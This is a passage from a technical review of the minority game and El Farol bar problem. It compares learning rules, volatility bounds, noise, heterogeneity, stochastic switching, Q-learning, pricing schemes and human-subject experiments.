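An error of two points matters even though it is small compared with A, which is typically about 100 in either direction when 10,001 players toss coins. Challet and colleagues put the relative difference between the standard score and the correct one at about 1/√N. The error matters because a player compares his modes over all histories. The other players' imbalance favours mode a after some histories and mode b after others, so most of it cancels out, but his own error does not cancel because it always favours the unused mode. De Martino and Marsili give the same explanation in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*: the other players' contributions to A are uncorrelated with his choice, while his own is "totally correlated" with it.

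At a given α, the typical size of the advantage that remains after the cancelling does not depend on N. The imbalances grow in proportion to √N, but a larger population also has more histories over which they average out. If the other players choose between their modes at random, the real advantage of one mode over another has a standard deviation of 1/√α points per round. At α = 1 this is one point, the same size as the error, whether there are 101 players or 10,001.

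Under the win-or-lose payoff, the error occurs only after one-vote majorities. When players choose by coin toss, these majorities occur in about 16% of rounds with 101 players and 1.6% with 10,001. The real difference between two modes, measured in wins per round, shrinks in the same proportion, so the error matters as much in the larger game as in the smaller one.

### The two learning rules side by side

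A player can correct the error by replacing his own choice, a_i, in A with the entry a that the mode would have given. The score then records what he would have earned with that mode. In the table, x_i is again the share of rounds in which player i uses mode a minus the share in which he uses mode b.

| | Own impact ignored (standard rule) | Own impact counted |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a mode's score | −a·A/N | −a·(A − a_i + a)/N |
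| Average change per round in the lead of mode a over mode b | −(1/N)·∂H/∂x_i | −(1/N)·∂σ²/∂x_i |
| Quantity that learning reduces | H | σ² |
| Long-run behaviour | Many players keep switching | Each player settles on one mode |
| Possible end states | One above α_c, a connected range below it | Exponentially many, separate from each other |

When players account for their own impact on the outcome, selfish learning benefits the group. Under the linear payoff, any move that raises a player's payoff raises the total payoff by twice as much. Suppose A is 3 and a losing player changes sides. That player's payoff rises from −3 to 1, a gain of 4, while the total rises from −9 to −1, a gain of 8. As players move to modes that actually earn more, σ² therefore falls until nobody can gain by changing modes.

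Each player then uses a single mode, because σ² is linear in x_i when the other players' behaviour is fixed. It is therefore lowest at x_i = +1 or x_i = −1, unless both modes give the same σ². Under the standard rule, however, learning can stop with x_i between these values, as it did for the player who used mode b three quarters of the time.

Marsili and colleagues derived both results by averaging over many rounds with random histories. In the herding regime, the averaged equation for the standard rule holds only if players respond weakly to score differences. Otherwise they follow the two-step cycle, in which they keep switching to modes that lose once everybody uses them. Marsili and colleagues concede that it is probably unrealistic for players not to notice this, and suggest that the players' rationality may be "bounded below the level of common sense".

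### How low volatility can go with two modes each

When players account for their own impact, they reach a pure equilibrium of a restricted game, in which each player can choose only among his S modes. At this equilibrium, no player can raise his average payoff over all histories by switching to another of his modes. This condition is weaker than requiring an almost even split after every history, because a mode that improves a player's choice after one history may worsen it after another.

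With 101 players, a memory of m = 6 and S = 2 strategies each, the players can choose their strategies in 2^101, or about 2.5 × 10^30, combinations. A given combination produces a one-vote majority after any one history with a probability of about 0.158, and after all 64 histories with a probability of about 10^−51. The expected number of combinations that always split the players as evenly as possible is therefore about 10^−21, so even perfectly informed players could almost never reach the lowest possible volatility of 1/N.

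For S = 2, Challet and colleagues give an approximate lower bound on volatility at a restricted equilibrium in a large population:

σ²/N ≥ [1 − 1/√(πα)]²,

when α is above 1/π, or about 0.32, and zero when it is below. At α = 1, 1/√π is 0.564, so the bound is (1 − 0.564)², or 0.19.

For standard learners at the same α, the equations for the coordinated regime give v = 0.558, c = 0.605 and χ = 1.33, with 43% of the players frozen. The predictable part of their volatility, H/N, is 0.148 and the part due to switching, 1 − G, is 0.198. These add up to 0.35, compared with 1 for coin-tossers. Roughly 0.16 of the 0.35 arises because players ignore their own impact, and 0.19 because they have only two modes.

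With 127 players and m = 7, α is almost exactly 1. At most 63 players can win. These volatilities correspond to about 59.0 winners for coin-tossers, 60.8 for standard learners and 61.5 at the bound.

| α | Volatility of standard learners | Approximate lower bound at a restricted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.337 (α_c) | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| 0.634 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
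| 10.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The last row shows that counting one's own impact also matters when memories are long. Standard learners then perform close to chance, but players who count their own impact stay with the better mode even when its advantage is small, and these small advantages add up across the population.

Adding modes also has different effects under the two rules. The 1/√π in the bound is the average of the larger of two draws from a standard normal distribution. With S modes, it becomes the average of the largest of S draws, so at α = 1 the bound falls from 0.19 for two modes to about 0.02 for three. Marsili and colleagues confirmed in simulations that equilibrium volatility falls as S rises. Under the standard rule, extra modes help only slightly and then push the population into the herding regime.

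#### How good is the bound?

Marsili and colleagues found that the bound is close to the typical volatility at equilibrium, especially when S is small. It is only approximate because it relies on the replica assumption that all copies of the system behave alike. That assumption is sound for H but fails for σ², which has a separate local minimum at each restricted equilibrium. De Martino and Marsili calculated that the number of these equilibria grows exponentially with N, and confirmed this by checking every combination in populations of up to 20 players.

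The simple assumption that all pairs of copies are equally alike fails at every α. At α = 1, it implies that the number of lowest-volatility states is about e^(−0.13N), which is less than one, although at least one such state must exist. A better approximation sorts the copies into groups that are more alike within each group than between groups. It agrees very well with simulations, although an exact solution probably requires infinitely many such refinements. With this approximation, volatility per player reaches zero only when α is below about 0.09, instead of 0.32, so the bound of almost zero at α_c is too optimistic.

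#### Real histories help players who count their own impact

These results assume random histories. When players respond to the game's actual past outcomes, standard learners switch strategies often enough that nearly every possible history occurs. Players who account for their own impact on the outcome each settle on one strategy, so a given history always leads to the same winning side and therefore the same next history, and the sequence soon repeats.

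In simulations, the length of the repeating cycle grew only as the square root of the number of possible histories, so the players have to coordinate on far fewer histories, as if α were much smaller. Marsili and colleagues conclude that in a large population σ²/N falls towards zero.

### Partial correction and mixed populations

The exact correction requires a player to know how the outcome would have changed if he had switched. Under the linear payoff he can work this out from A and his own choice, but if he learns only which side won, he cannot tell whether his choice was decisive. Marsili and colleagues propose a simpler correction, which gives the mode in use a bonus of η points per round. Setting η = 1 cancels the average undeserved point and leads to the same equilibria as the exact correction.

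Marsili and colleagues found that smaller bonuses, with η anywhere between 0 and 1, also improve both individual payoffs and the collective result. Above α_c the improvement grows gradually with η, but below α_c even an arbitrarily small bonus reduces volatility by a definite amount. This is probably because many combinations of x_i make H zero in the herding regime. The standard scores do not favour any of these combinations, so a slight preference for the mode in use can determine which one the players reach.

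Galla and De Martino studied populations in which players differ in how they account for their own impact. A share q of the players follow the standard rule. Each of the others has a fixed correction η, drawn at random between −1 and 0. A negative η means that a player counts his own choice more than once, which makes the mode he is using look even worse than under the standard rule.

H still reaches zero at small α if some fixed share of the players follow the standard rule, as in the other mixed games Galla and De Martino examined. Simulations with shares from 0 to 100% agreed with their calculation. They call the state with H = 0 "efficient" and the standard players "optimal", but they mean informational efficiency, so the players may still waste many winning places.

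Galla and De Martino's result does not cover a mixture of standard players and players who correctly count their own impact, since that requires a positive η. They excluded positive values because a different transition then occurs first as α falls, and it appears to prevent H from reaching zero. If so, even a modest share of players who count their own impact would leave some predictability in the results.

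### What economists' learning models predict

Economists usually study players who learn about the two sides directly, without response modes. Kets and Voorneveld found that predictions for the minority game differ considerably between learning processes, but several processes lead towards equilibria in which at most one player randomises.

Replicator dynamics is a learning process in which a player becomes more likely to choose an option if it earns more than his current average. Kets and Voorneveld proved that the set of equilibria in which at most one player randomizes is stable under this process, so play returns to the set after a small disturbance. All other rest points are unstable, including the symmetric mixed equilibrium. If everybody is tossing coins and a few players start to lean towards one side, the others do better by leaning the other way, and the population moves away from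 coin-tossing. When players in the physics model take their own impact into account, its learning equation becomes the replicator equation, apart from the speed of learning.

Under fictitious play, each player assumes that the others will choose each side as often as they have in the past, and picks the best reply. Kets notes that players' beliefs converge to a Nash equilibrium, as they do in every congestion game (a game in which an option's payoff depends on how many players use it). Their choices may not converge, however. If all the players start with the same beliefs and break ties the same way, they can all choose +1, then all choose −1, and so on. Each side's frequency approaches one half, so beliefs converge to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, but nobody ever wins.

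Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied a related game in which players choose whether to enter a market. An entrant earns less the more others enter, while staying out usually pays a fixed amount. Duffy and Hopkins show that learning leads to "sorting", in which some players end up permanently in the market and the others permanently out.

According to Kets's summary, players in the market entry game end up in a pure equilibrium with certainty under the basic reinforcement model, in which they update only the option they have used, provided that the market's capacity is not a whole number. If they also update the unused option, they end up close to a pure equilibrium, with some randomness left in their choices. So updating unused options does not in itself prevent players from sorting themselves between the options, as long as they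 score the unused ones correctly. These results do not automatically carry over to the minority game, because the market entry game has a safe option, which the minority game lacks, and some versions of it have strict equilibria.

### Is the physics model really so different?

Kets argues that the physics model is closer to these models than it looks. It turns scores into probabilities with the logit rule, which is common in economics. Updating the scores of unused modes resembles hypothetical reinforcement and stochastic fictitious play, which is fictitious play with some randomness in players' choices. Kets defends having players ignore their own impact as a compromise that lets players with limited reasoning ability consider forgone payoffs without complicated calculations. This defence is more convincing when players see only the winning side than when they know A, because knowing A lets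 them correct for their own impact with a simple subtraction.

Despite the resemblance, most of the standard models predict that play settles at a pure equilibrium, while in the physics model the imbalance keeps fluctuating. In *Learning with fixed rules*, Kets (2011) argues that the physics model differs from many standard ones because its players have a fixed set of response modes. But the fixed sets alone do not explain the continued fluctuations, because players with the same sets settle down once they account for their own impact. The fixed sets limit how good the final equilibrium can be.

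Kets considers several objections to giving players fixed, random sets of modes. One is that most modes make no intuitive sense, so it might be better to include only those that people plausibly use. She replies that whether a mode makes sense in this game depends on the modes the other players use, and that a researcher who selects modes by hand instead of drawing them at random may simply be fitting the data. She adds that players will sort themselves into groups whose actions cancel out, whatever modes they have, but this is too strong, because the groups' actions do not cancel in the herding regime.

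Another objection is that there is no obvious reason for players to have different modes. Kets replies that people come to the game with different experiences, and that other economic models also assign players fixed types.

It is harder to explain why players keep the same few rules when each would gain from having more. Kets suggests that people with limited reasoning ability consider only rules that have worked well for them before. Past success might explain why a player starts with a few rules, but not why he keeps them after they begin to fail. Kets also notes that the exact number of rules does not change the model's qualitative behaviour. It does, however, help determine which regime a particular population is in.

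## Ways to reduce herding

Players stop herding if they count their own impact. Several other changes also help when α is below α_c, mostly by reducing the number of players who switch together. To compare their effects, we can use a game with 101 players and m = 3, where α is 0.079. Under the standard rule, the volatility is about 5 and about 42 players win in an average round, compared with 46.5 when everybody tosses a coin.

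### Slower choice

Under the standard rule, a player uses his highest-scoring mode however small its lead. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, made the choice less abrupt with the logit rule:

probability of using mode s = e^(ΓU_s) / Σ e^(ΓU_r),

where U_s is the virtual score of mode s and the sum includes all of the player's own modes. If Γ is zero, he picks a mode at random, and if Γ is infinite, he follows the standard rule. With two modes and Γ = 1, a lead of one point makes him use the better mode 73% of the time. With Γ = 0.1, he uses it only 52% of the time.

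Cavagna and colleagues call 1/Γ the temperature. They simulated 100 players at α = 0.1 in a version of the game where players choose an amount as well as a side. Volatility was below the coin-toss value across a more than 100-fold range of temperatures. Players who often used their worse strategy therefore did better as a group than players who always used their best one.

Marsili and Challet, in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, explain why with a game that has no histories, so that players learn about the two sides directly. Everybody starts with level scores, so all players always have the same scores. Let y be Γ/2 times the lead of side +1 over side −1. In a large population A/N is then about tanh y, and after each round

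new y = y − Γ·tanh y.

When y is small, tanh y is almost equal to y, so the new value is about (1 − Γ)y. If Γ is below 2, y shrinks to zero and the players end up choosing each side with equal probability. If Γ is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. With Γ = 2.5, y goes from 0.1 to −0.15 to 0.22, and the swings keep growing until y alternates between about +0.89 and −0.89. About 86% of the players then choose the same side in each round, and that side changes every round.

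In the full game, Marsili and Challet find a similar threshold below α_c:

Γ_c = 4 / [(1 + √α)²·(1 − c)],

where c is again the average of x_i². In the example c is about 0.09 and Γ_c about 2.7. Simulations show a gradual change around this value instead of a sharp transition. When Γ is far below it, players switch almost independently of each other and volatility is close to (1 − c)/2. That is 0.46 in the example, which means about 48 winners instead of 42.

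### What the dispute about noise settled

Cavagna and colleagues found that volatility returned to the coin-toss value at the highest temperatures. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000) replied in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market* that this was an artefact of short simulations. Players with a high temperature respond only to large differences in score, which take many rounds to build up, and until then they choose almost at random. They argued that above α_c, temperature affects only how long the population takes to settle.

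Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (2000), in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, accepted the point about short runs and added that the settling time is proportional to N times the temperature. But they maintained that noise reduces volatility when α is below α_c, citing runs of about a million rounds at α = 0.1 and α = 0.25. They also objected that the equations in the Comment average over players' random choices and so miss correlated fluctuations.

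Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, found the same two effects with 101 players. When they stopped every run after a fixed time, slow learners looked like coin-tossers. When they continued each run until volatility stopped changing, slower learning reduced volatility to roughly half the coin-toss value when players had short memories. Slower learning also made the players' earnings more equal.

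Marsili and Challet later showed that each side was partly right. Random fluctuations do belong in the equations, but the players still end up where H is lowest, as the Comment had assumed. Above α_c there is only one such state and the fluctuations of different players are uncorrelated, so Γ has no effect on volatility. Below α_c the fluctuations are correlated, and volatility rises with Γ. They interpret Γ as a learning rate because a player with a low Γ in effect averages over more rounds before reacting.

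This conclusion depends on the kind of noise. Under the logit rule, a player uses his worse mode less often as his better mode's lead grows, so frozen players eventually stop using it. Sherrington, Coolen and Heimel (2002), in *Stochastic decision-making in the minority game*, compared this with a rule under which a player uses his worse mode with a fixed probability, however far behind it is. This fixed noise raises volatility at every α above the critical point, because frozen players never settle completely. It also moves the critical point to a lower α. Below the critical point, it lowers volatility up to an optimal amount, beyond which more noise raises it again.

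Slow learning requires no new information, but it takes many rounds. As a rule of thumb for simulations, Chakraborti and colleagues advise discarding the first 2,000 × 2^m/Γ rounds. For m = 3 and Γ = 0.1, that is 160,000 rounds, compared with 1,600 under the standard rule. Drivers choosing a road once a day would need more than 400 years to make that many choices.

Individual incentives mostly favour slow learning. Chakraborti and colleagues report that when groups with different learning rates play the game without histories, the slower learners do better. In the full game, a slow learner can still gain a little by always using the mode he already prefers. When H is zero, the gain is (|x_i| − x_i²)/2 points per round under the linear payoff, which is at most 1/8. The group also benefits from this, just as it does when players account for their own impact.

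### Unequal starting scores

In the standard game, every strategy's score starts at zero, so two players with the same pair of strategies always have their scores tie at the same moment and switch together. If they start with different scores, they switch at different times.

Whether these differences last depends on α. In the game without histories, each round changes every player's lead by the same amount, so a player who starts three points more inclined towards +1 than another stays three points more inclined. With histories, each history can change the players' leads in only one pattern, given by their ξ_i, so there are 2^m patterns. Below α_c, there are more adjustable players than patterns, so some combinations of their leads never change. Above α_c, there are fewer adjustable players than patterns, so no combination stays fixed and learning erases the starting scores.

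Wong, Lim and Luo, in *Diversity and Adaptation in Large Population Games*, measured how much diversity helps. Before play, they distributed R points at random between each player's modes, where R is odd. With two modes, the starting lead then has a standard deviation of √R points. Only players whose modes are almost tied can switch after a given round, and their share of the population falls as 1/√R. For short memories, Wong and colleagues calculated that each time a history comes up, the imbalance that follows it moves towards the other side by about

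N·√(2/(πR)).

With 101 players and R = 101, the imbalance after a given history alternates between two values about 8 apart, such as +4 and −4 or +7 and −1, instead of swinging by dozens of players. Volatility is between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on the two values.

This calculation puts volatility between 1/(2πρ) and 1/(πρ), where ρ is R/N. Players do better than coin-tossing once R is about a third of N. With 101 players, that is about 33 points, and the typical starting lead is six. These figures are rough at m = 3, because the calculation assumes more players for that many histories. But in simulations, volatility did fall as 1/ρ over a wide range, except when R was very small. Diversity made no difference above the critical point.

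Unequal starting scores can reduce herding even more when players learn slowly. Marsili and Challet calculated that with extremely unequal scores, σ²/N falls to zero in proportion to α. Adding players while the number of histories stays fixed then no longer increases the typical imbalance. Unequal starting scores also raise Γ_c, so players can react faster before they begin to herd.

Diversity makes the game slower to settle, because fewer players adjust in each round. Wong and colleagues found that the time to settle grows as √ρ. Some players win more than others during this period, and frozen players never even out the difference. The benefit of diversity is also temporary if old results lose weight, since players then gradually forget their starting scores.

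A player would not gain by making his own strategies' scores equal while other players' scores remained unequal. He would join the few players who switch, and those players keep moving to the side that has just become crowded. He could gain from a longer memory, however, as in the standard herding cycle.

### Random switching by the losers

Players can do much better if they know how large the last majority was. In *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011) replace response modes and scores with a simpler rule. Winners stay, and each loser switches with a probability chosen so that about enough players move to even out the two options.

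Suppose 60 of 101 players are on side +1 and 41 are on side −1. The minority is Δ = 9 players short of 50. The split becomes as even as possible if 9 or 10 of the losers switch. Dhar and colleagues calculate that the average number of switchers should be 9.16, so each of the 60 losers switches with a probability of 9.16/60, or 15.3%.

The chance that exactly 9 or 10 players switch is only about 27%, but the number of switchers has a standard deviation of just 2.8, so the smaller side usually ends up within three players of 50. If the new split is 53 to 48, Δ is 2, and each of the 53 losers switches with probability 4.1%.

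Swings become small because fewer players move at random as the imbalance shrinks. When all N players toss a coin, the fluctuations are of order √N. Here, if the shortfall is Δ, about Δ players move, and the error in their number is about √Δ. A shortfall of 10,000 therefore becomes about 100, then 10, then 3. The number of rounds needed grows as log log N, so even very large populations need only a few.

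In a large population with Δ = 9, an average of 9.16 losers switch, slightly more than Δ. Each loser then has about a 43% chance of winning whether he stays or switches. A winner has a 57% chance if he stays and 31% if he switches, so nobody can improve his chances in the next round by breaking the rule.

This argument fails once the split is 50 to 51. In this trapping state, the same 51 players lose every round. Dhar and colleagues prove that no pair of small switching rates, one for each side, removes the incentive to deviate. Sasidevan and Dhar later proposed co-action equilibrium for this state.

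One practical proposal is an occasional reset, in which every player switches with a small probability. One of the simulated settings, with 2,001 players, would correspond to a probability of about 7% for 101 players. About seven players would then move, and the typical imbalance after the reset would be about 4, half of what it would be if everyone chose by coin toss. The players could also agree to wait a set number of rounds before each reset. Longer waits waste fewer places but leave the losers losing for longer, and the model can't be used to decide which matters more.

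#### Knowing less about the majority

Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, studied players who can only guess the shortfall Δ, which is how far the number of winners falls below its maximum, M. If all players guess g times the true value, they still reach an even split as long as g is below 2. At g = 2, about twice as many players move as should, so the majority changes sides but stays the same size. Above 2, the shortfall settles at (M + 1)(g − 2)/g. With 101 players and g = 3, the shortfall is 17, so the players split 68 to 33 in every round, which is far worse than coin-tossing.

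The same limit applies to the average guess if players' guesses differ and change every round. Players who always guess higher than others switch more often and win less, so a player has a reason to guess low when the others guess high.

Biswas and colleagues also let players ignore the actual shortfall, Δ, and follow a shared schedule of assumed values that starts near √M and slowly declines. The actual shortfall then declines too, staying at about half the assumed value. If the assumed values decline too fast, players stop switching while the two groups are still uneven.

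Players need even less information under a rule that Reents, Metzler and Kinzel proposed, in which every loser switches with the same fixed probability. They need to know only whether they won and the number of players, N, so that they can set the probability at about 1/N. Play settles more slowly, however. Dhar and colleagues put the settling time at about √N rounds, while Chakraborti and colleagues put it at log N. The first figure is more plausible, because the initial shortfall is of order √N and less than one player moves per round on average. But while the majority is still large, a loser would do better by switching immediately than by waiting.

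One player who always tosses a coin can keep the others from losing permanently. The population then settles into the equilibrium in which only he chooses at random. He never wins, and each of the others wins half the time. Biswas and colleagues found that with two such players everybody can win equally often, but with small fluctuations. With many such players, the fluctuations grow back to order √N.

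### Learning from one's own rewards

Another approach is to let players learn only from the choices they actually make. In *Optimal coordination of resources*, a study of Q-learning in the minority game, each player keeps a table of estimated values for going to the bar and staying away. *Optimal coordination of resources* (2023) starts all the values at zero and gives each player a random first action. After that, players choose with a logit rule based on the values, and all of them update their tables after every round. The usual Q-learning update is

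new Q = old Q + κ·(reward + γ × best value in the next state − old Q),

where κ is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to future rewards.

This avoids the scoring error of the standard game, because unused options gain no points.

Good coordination still depends on the temperature, which sets how randomly players choose. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), Q-learners with a low temperature get stuck in partial coordination. At moderate temperatures they coordinate optimally if they value both past experience and future rewards. At high temperatures they do worse than coin-tossers. The last result cannot hold at every high temperature, because players with an infinite temperature are coin-tossers. The review also describes mixed populations in which resource use is best at a particular mixing proportion, where behaviour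 changes abruptly.

Q-learning also did well in earlier studies. Chakraborti and colleagues describe work by Catteeuw and Manderick in which Q-learners without histories reached |A| = 1, as did players using several simpler reinforcement rules. When players could change their learning rule by a process resembling natural selection, Q-learning prevailed. In a study by Andrecut and Ali, players used Q-learning to choose between response modes, and the fluctuations were similar to those at a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game. An almost even split is an equilibrium, so the difficulty is reaching it, and no player can work out the right temperature from his own rewards.

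Players can also keep the standard scoring rule but replace strategies that do badly. In several studies that Chakraborti and colleagues review, the worst performers drew new strategies at random or copied those of the best players. This helped both individual players and the population, in some cases dramatically.

### Changing prizes, prices and information

Changing the payoffs, a natural response to crowding, has little effect on the regime. Chakraborti and colleagues report that the critical point does not move for any payoff that treats the two sides symmetrically and rises with the size of the opposing majority. *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* describes the transition as "remarkably robust", since it persists when the players' information comes from outside the game and when their modes evolve.

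Higher stakes can make herding worse. Under the logit rule, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling Γ, so the players react more strongly to each result. Under the linear payoff, a toll that charged each player for the harm he does to others would also have this effect. When a player moves to the smaller side, the others together gain as much as he does, so the toll would double the difference between his options. Players already have the right incentive to avoid the crowd, but below α_c they herd because they respond to that incentive together.

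A price that changes with demand might spread customers out, but it is also a signal that everyone sees. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) makes the bar a player. It sets a price p, and a customer who goes receives U(K) − p, where K is attendance and U(K) is the value of an evening with that many people. The bar learns to forecast demand and adjusts its discounts to maximise long-run profit, while customers learn whether to go.

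In this model, customers who stay at home learn nothing about attendance. Polenakis and colleagues say that those who go see only some of the others who went, but in their formula each customer sees all K − 1 of them. Either way, each customer's record is biased because it covers only the evenings when they went.

The price only moves money from customers to the bar, so it improves total welfare only if it brings attendance closer to the best level. But a bar with market power may charge so much that too few people come. Polenakis and colleagues also describe how a discount could cause overcrowding, which keeps customers away the following week and prompts another discount. They expect the best results when both sides learn slowly, which fits the earlier results on Γ. This is still a proposal, as they ran no simulations and assume without proof that learning converges. They also note that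 customers who understood the bar's algorithm might manipulate it, for instance by staying away to bring the price down.

The effects of changing the shared history are better understood. If the 101 players remember six results instead of three, they move into the coordinated regime, but they must learn how their strategies perform over 64 histories instead of eight. Giving each player a separate random history, as Cavagna did, also prevents herding, but it only reduces volatility to the level expected if everyone chose by coin toss.

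### The options compared

The volatilities below are for 101 players, who have a volatility of about 5 under the standard rule with m = 3.

| Change | What players must know | Effect on herding | Main cost | Could one player gain by departing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower choice (low Γ) | Nothing new | Volatility about 0.46 | Very long settling time | Slightly, by always using his preferred mode |
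| Unequal starting scores | Nothing new | Volatility roughly 0.16 to 0.32 if R = N | Slower settling and unequal early winnings | Not by levelling his scores, but a longer memory could help |
| Switching that depends on the last majority | N and the size of the majority | Almost even split within a few rounds | Permanent losers unless players reset | Not in the next round, until the split is 50 to 51 |
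| Switching with a fixed probability of about 1/N | N and whether he won | Almost even split after about √N rounds | Slower, with the same permanent losers | Yes, by switching at once while the majority is large |
| Q-learning | His own rewards and the current state | Ranges from optimal to worse than coin-tossing | Depends on the right temperature | Not in the next round, once the split is almost even |
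| Longer shared history (m = 6) | The last six winning sides | Volatility about 0.22 | More to learn, and predictable winning sides | Yes, by acquiring more modes |
| Prices that respond to demand | The current price | Untested | Possible price cycles and overcharging | Possibly, by manipulating the price |

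## Testing the predictions on people

The results so far come from programmed players, but since the early 2000s researchers have also had people play the minority game, mostly in groups of three to 15. People who stay in the same group usually win more often than they would if everyone chose at random, and few of them do choose at random. It is much less clear whether their success depends on α.

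### Groups that stay together

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), Bottazzi and Devetag had fixed groups of five play 100 rounds for a set reward per win. Some participants saw only which side had won, while others also saw what each member of their group had chosen. The researchers also varied how many past results appeared on the screen.

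If five people choose by tossing coins, an average of 1.56 win each round, out of a possible two. Most groups in the experiments did significantly better than this. Groups did not win more when players could see individual choices, but they seemed to do better when players could see more than the latest result. According to Kets, groups did best with an intermediate-length record of past results.

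Participants' choices were more closely related to their own earlier choices than to earlier winning sides. In an earlier report, *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games* (2002), Bottazzi and Devetag describe many of them as "inertial" because they repeated their last choice more often than chance. They seemed to do this even more when they could see everybody's choices. Kets adds that they were especially likely to repeat a choice that had just won. Bottazzi and Devetag concluded that participants also adapted to each other, because inertia and differences between people were not enough to explain the groups' success.

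Two experiments used larger groups. Chmura and Pitz (2004), in *Minority Game*, had nine people choose between road A and road B for 100 rounds, and those on the less crowded road received a positive payoff. In later work, they found that people given more information stuck to their choices more often, and that Chinese participants did so more than German ones. Płatkowski and Ramsza (2003), in *Playing minority game*, had 15 students play the standard game and compared volatility under different amounts of information. Kets reports that all these experiments broadly show an average split close to even, but that the numbers on each side keep fluctuating in a way the symmetric mixed equilibrium does not explain.

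### Listening to players think

Because choices alone don't reveal people's reasons, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, replaced each player with a team of three people who discussed every move on camera in a separate room. Twelve groups of three teams played 100 rounds, and each win earned a team €0.75 to share. Half of the groups learned only which side had won, and the other half saw each team's choice.

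With three players, either one wins or nobody does. A² is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, so if w is the share of rounds with a winner,

σ²/N = 3 − 8w/3.

Players who choose by coin toss produce a winner in 75% of rounds, which gives a volatility of 1. Ten of the 12 groups produced a winner more often than that, so their volatility was lower. In all but one group, a larger share of rounds had a winner in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25.

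Only 0.6% of the suggested moves were to choose at random. About 80% were to choose A or B in the next round, and about 9% were plans for several rounds, such as always choosing the same side or alternating.

About two thirds of the statements gave no reason for the proposed move. Among the rest, 53.5% of the reasons concerned the other teams' behaviour and 32.5% the team's own past choices and payoffs. Teams that learned only the winning side talked more about themselves, while those that saw every choice talked mostly about the others. Only about 4% of the reasons concerned what other teams might believe, although teams that reasoned this way tended to earn more than average.

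About a tenth of the reasons referred to patterns in the sequence of winning sides, which is the only information a response mode uses. This gives little direct support to the physics model's idea that people choose among tables of responses to past results. It doesn't rule the model out, since people may follow rules they never put into words.

Coding the discussions was somewhat subjective. Agreement between the two coders was just below the usual standard, so Devetag and colleagues analysed only the statements that both had classified in the same way. They also compared their teams with the individual players in Bottazzi and Devetag's five-person groups and, after adjusting for group size, found no significant difference in efficiency.

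### Strangers with a randomising device

People are bad at producing random sequences, so they might fail to play the symmetric mixed equilibrium even if they wanted to. *The Minority of Three-Game* (Chmura, Güth and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 108 students in Jena that removed this obstacle. In each of 50 rounds, participants filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked X or Y, and the computer drew one to determine their choice. A participant who wanted to choose X or Y with equal probability could put in 50 of each.

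The computer matched participants with new opponents from a pool of nine after every round. Everybody saw the three choices and payoffs after each round and could look up information about the previous five rounds. A win paid €1.

On average, participants won 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for coin-tossers, and put in 49 X-balls. But participants behaved very differently from one another. One put in 50 X-balls every time, while another alternated between 100 and none.

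Chmura and colleagues then compared each participant's urns with the predictions of coin-tossing and seven learning rules. Basic reinforcement learning was the best fit for 29% of participants. Coin-tossing and a rule that combines reinforcement with learning about forgone payoffs were each the best fit for 24%. Models in which people form beliefs about their opponents did poorly. Participants mostly looked up payoffs from the previous round.

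These percentages show only which of the eight candidates best predicted each person's behaviour. Averaged over all participants, coin-tossing predicted behaviour about as well as the best learning rules. The candidates did not include the physics model, with its response modes and virtual scores.

The average winnings are also weaker evidence for equilibrium than they appear. If the nine people in a pool had split four to five in every round, random matching would still have put all three players on the same side in one sixth of the games. Each person would have won 27.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% in a fixed group of three that always had a winner. The design therefore left little room to do better than coin-tossing. It also prevented people from adapting to particular opponents, which players in the physics model do.

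### Asking for whole strategies

A person's rule is hard to work out from their choices because many rules could produce the same sequence. Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, asked participants to submit complete strategies instead. Between rounds, participants could revise their strategies and test new ones against those that others had submitted in the previous round.

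The strategies people devised were very diverse, but together they produced results close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Linde and colleagues then put them through a simulated evolutionary competition, and the surviving strategies coordinated much better. So some combinations of people's strategies work well together, but people do not necessarily arrive at those combinations themselves.

### Entering markets and choosing roads

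Earlier experiments on related games had found surprisingly good coordination. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people play a market entry game in the 1980s, the number of entrants was so close to the market's capacity that he compared it to magic.

Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport confirmed in 1998 that the number of entrants quickly approaches its equilibrium value. However, Kets reports that individuals differed greatly from one another and kept changing their behaviour, even with experience. Telling them what others had done sometimes lowered average payoffs.

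Players do not always coordinate this well. Devetag and colleagues describe a study by Rami Zwick and Rapoport in which even the average number of entrants did not converge. That study used a non-linear payoff and penalized departures from equilibrium much more heavily. By contrast, Kets notes that Duffy and Hopkins's participants settled into a pure equilibrium after many rounds if they could see each other's choices. She suggests that a player who visibly keeps entering can deter others. This doesn't work in the minority game, where a player who expects to lose on either side is no worse off joining the crowd.

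Route-choice games are closer to the minority game, because neither option has a guaranteed payoff. In *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (2003), Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues had 18 people choose between a main road and a side road with less capacity in each of 200 rounds. Average traffic on each road was close to equilibrium, but large fluctuations continued to the end. Telling people the travel times on both roads reduced the fluctuations only slightly.

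Selten and colleagues identified two main ways of responding. Direct responders switched roads after a bad trip. Contrarian responders switched after a good trip and stayed after a bad one, which would make sense if they expected other drivers to leave the crowded road.

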